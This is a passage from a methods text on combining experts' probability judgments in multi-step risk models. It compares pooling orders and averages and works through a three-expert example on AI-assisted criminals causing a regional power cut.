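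The median suits a panel in which someone might exaggerate or misread a question. It is a poor guide to expected losses, because it would stay at 1 percent even if the most worried expert became certain of disaster. For uncertain quantities, such as the number of attackers, it also matters whether the analyst takes the median before or after combining the experts' judgments. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared the options across 49 studies and found that the median of the experts' combined distributions predicted better than a combination of their separate medians. Researchers could check the true values of the quantities in these studies, so the finding doesn't show how to pool probabilities of rare events.

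### A procedure for a model with several nodes

Since no order or rule is best for every purpose, it helps to make the choice early and show how much depends on it. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the cases and the graph. Define the harm, the period and every node, and let the arrows follow the order of events. Don't split or merge cases after the answers are in, because that can change a logarithmic pool.
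2. State the rule before seeing any results. Write down which order gives the main figure, which average and weights to use, and what to do about zeros and skipped questions.
3. Collect the answers and keep each expert's row together, under a code if the experts want anonymity. Mark the answers that fall outside an expert's field.
4. Run both orders with the same average and weights.
5. Report both results, the gap between them and each expert's own output.
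6. Find the nodes that cause the gap. For each node in turn, replace every expert's answer with the average answer and run output pooling again. If the gap shrinks a lot, that node matters.
7. Go back to the experts about those nodes. If anyone revises an answer, publish the results from before and after.

The second step does most to prevent abuse, since a developer who has seen all the possible results can always find a respectable argument for the lowest. The third step helps people who use the model later. *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* calls reusing judgments that experts made for another decision, or for none in particular, the "textbook problem". A regulator who has a different limit, or who trusts one of the experts more, can pool the rows again but can do little with a published average.

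### Four steps and three experts

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that criminals with AI tools will cause a week-long power cut in a region this year, and the regulator's limit is 5 percent. Each expert gives a probability for every step, conditional on the steps before it. The analyst has declared in advance that the main figure will come from output pooling, using a linear pool with equal weights, because the same three people answer every question and all the steps depend on how capable AI systems are.

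| | A group tries | It breaks in | It reaches the control systems | Power stays off for a week | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 16.8% |
| Expert 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 0.72% |
| Expert 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 0.72% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 6.1% |

Output pooling gives 6.1 percent, which is over the limit. Node pooling gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3.75 percent, which is under it. The other averages show what an analyst could have reported without a declared rule:

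| | Node pooling | Output pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.75% | 6.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Median | 1.2% | 0.72% |

The highest of the six figures is more than eight times the lowest and is the only one that exceeds the limit. Expert 1 accounts for 92 percent of that figure. The next table shows how the gap of 2.33 percentage points changes when the analyst sets one node at a time to its average.

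| Node set to its average | Output pooling | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A group tries | 5.27% | 1.52 points |
| It breaks in | 4.20% | 0.45 points |
| It reaches the control systems | 3.84% | 0.09 points |
| Power stays off for a week | 6.10% | 2.35 points |

Nearly all of the gap depends on the third node, where Expert 1's estimate is far above the others'. Expert 1's estimate for breaking in is also well above theirs. The disagreement about how long the power would stay off has almost no effect on the gap, so the analyst needn't spend the experts' time on it.

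The analyst then asks why expert 1 thinks criminals who break in would reach the control systems 70 percent of the time. If expert 1 was picturing old equipment that the region has already replaced, and lowers the answer to 30 percent, output pooling gives 2.9 percent and node pooling gives 2.1 percent, both under the limit. If expert 1 instead knows of a recent test in which an AI system made this step easily, and persuades the other two experts to answer 70 percent as well, the results are 9.0 and 8.8 percent, both over the limit. In either case, resolving this disagreement matters far more than choosing an order.

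If nobody changes their mind, the declared rule gives 6.1 percent and the region fails. Someone who objects to the rule can work out what they would have to believe to reach the opposite verdict. If there is a probability *k* that one of the three experts is right about the whole chain, and otherwise being right at one step has no bearing on the next, the risk is

6.08*k* + 3.75(1 − *k*) percent

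This exceeds 5 percent when *k* is above about 0.54. The regulator and the developer can then argue about whether an expert who is right about break-ins is likely to be right about control systems too. The experts' past forecasts might help to answer that question.
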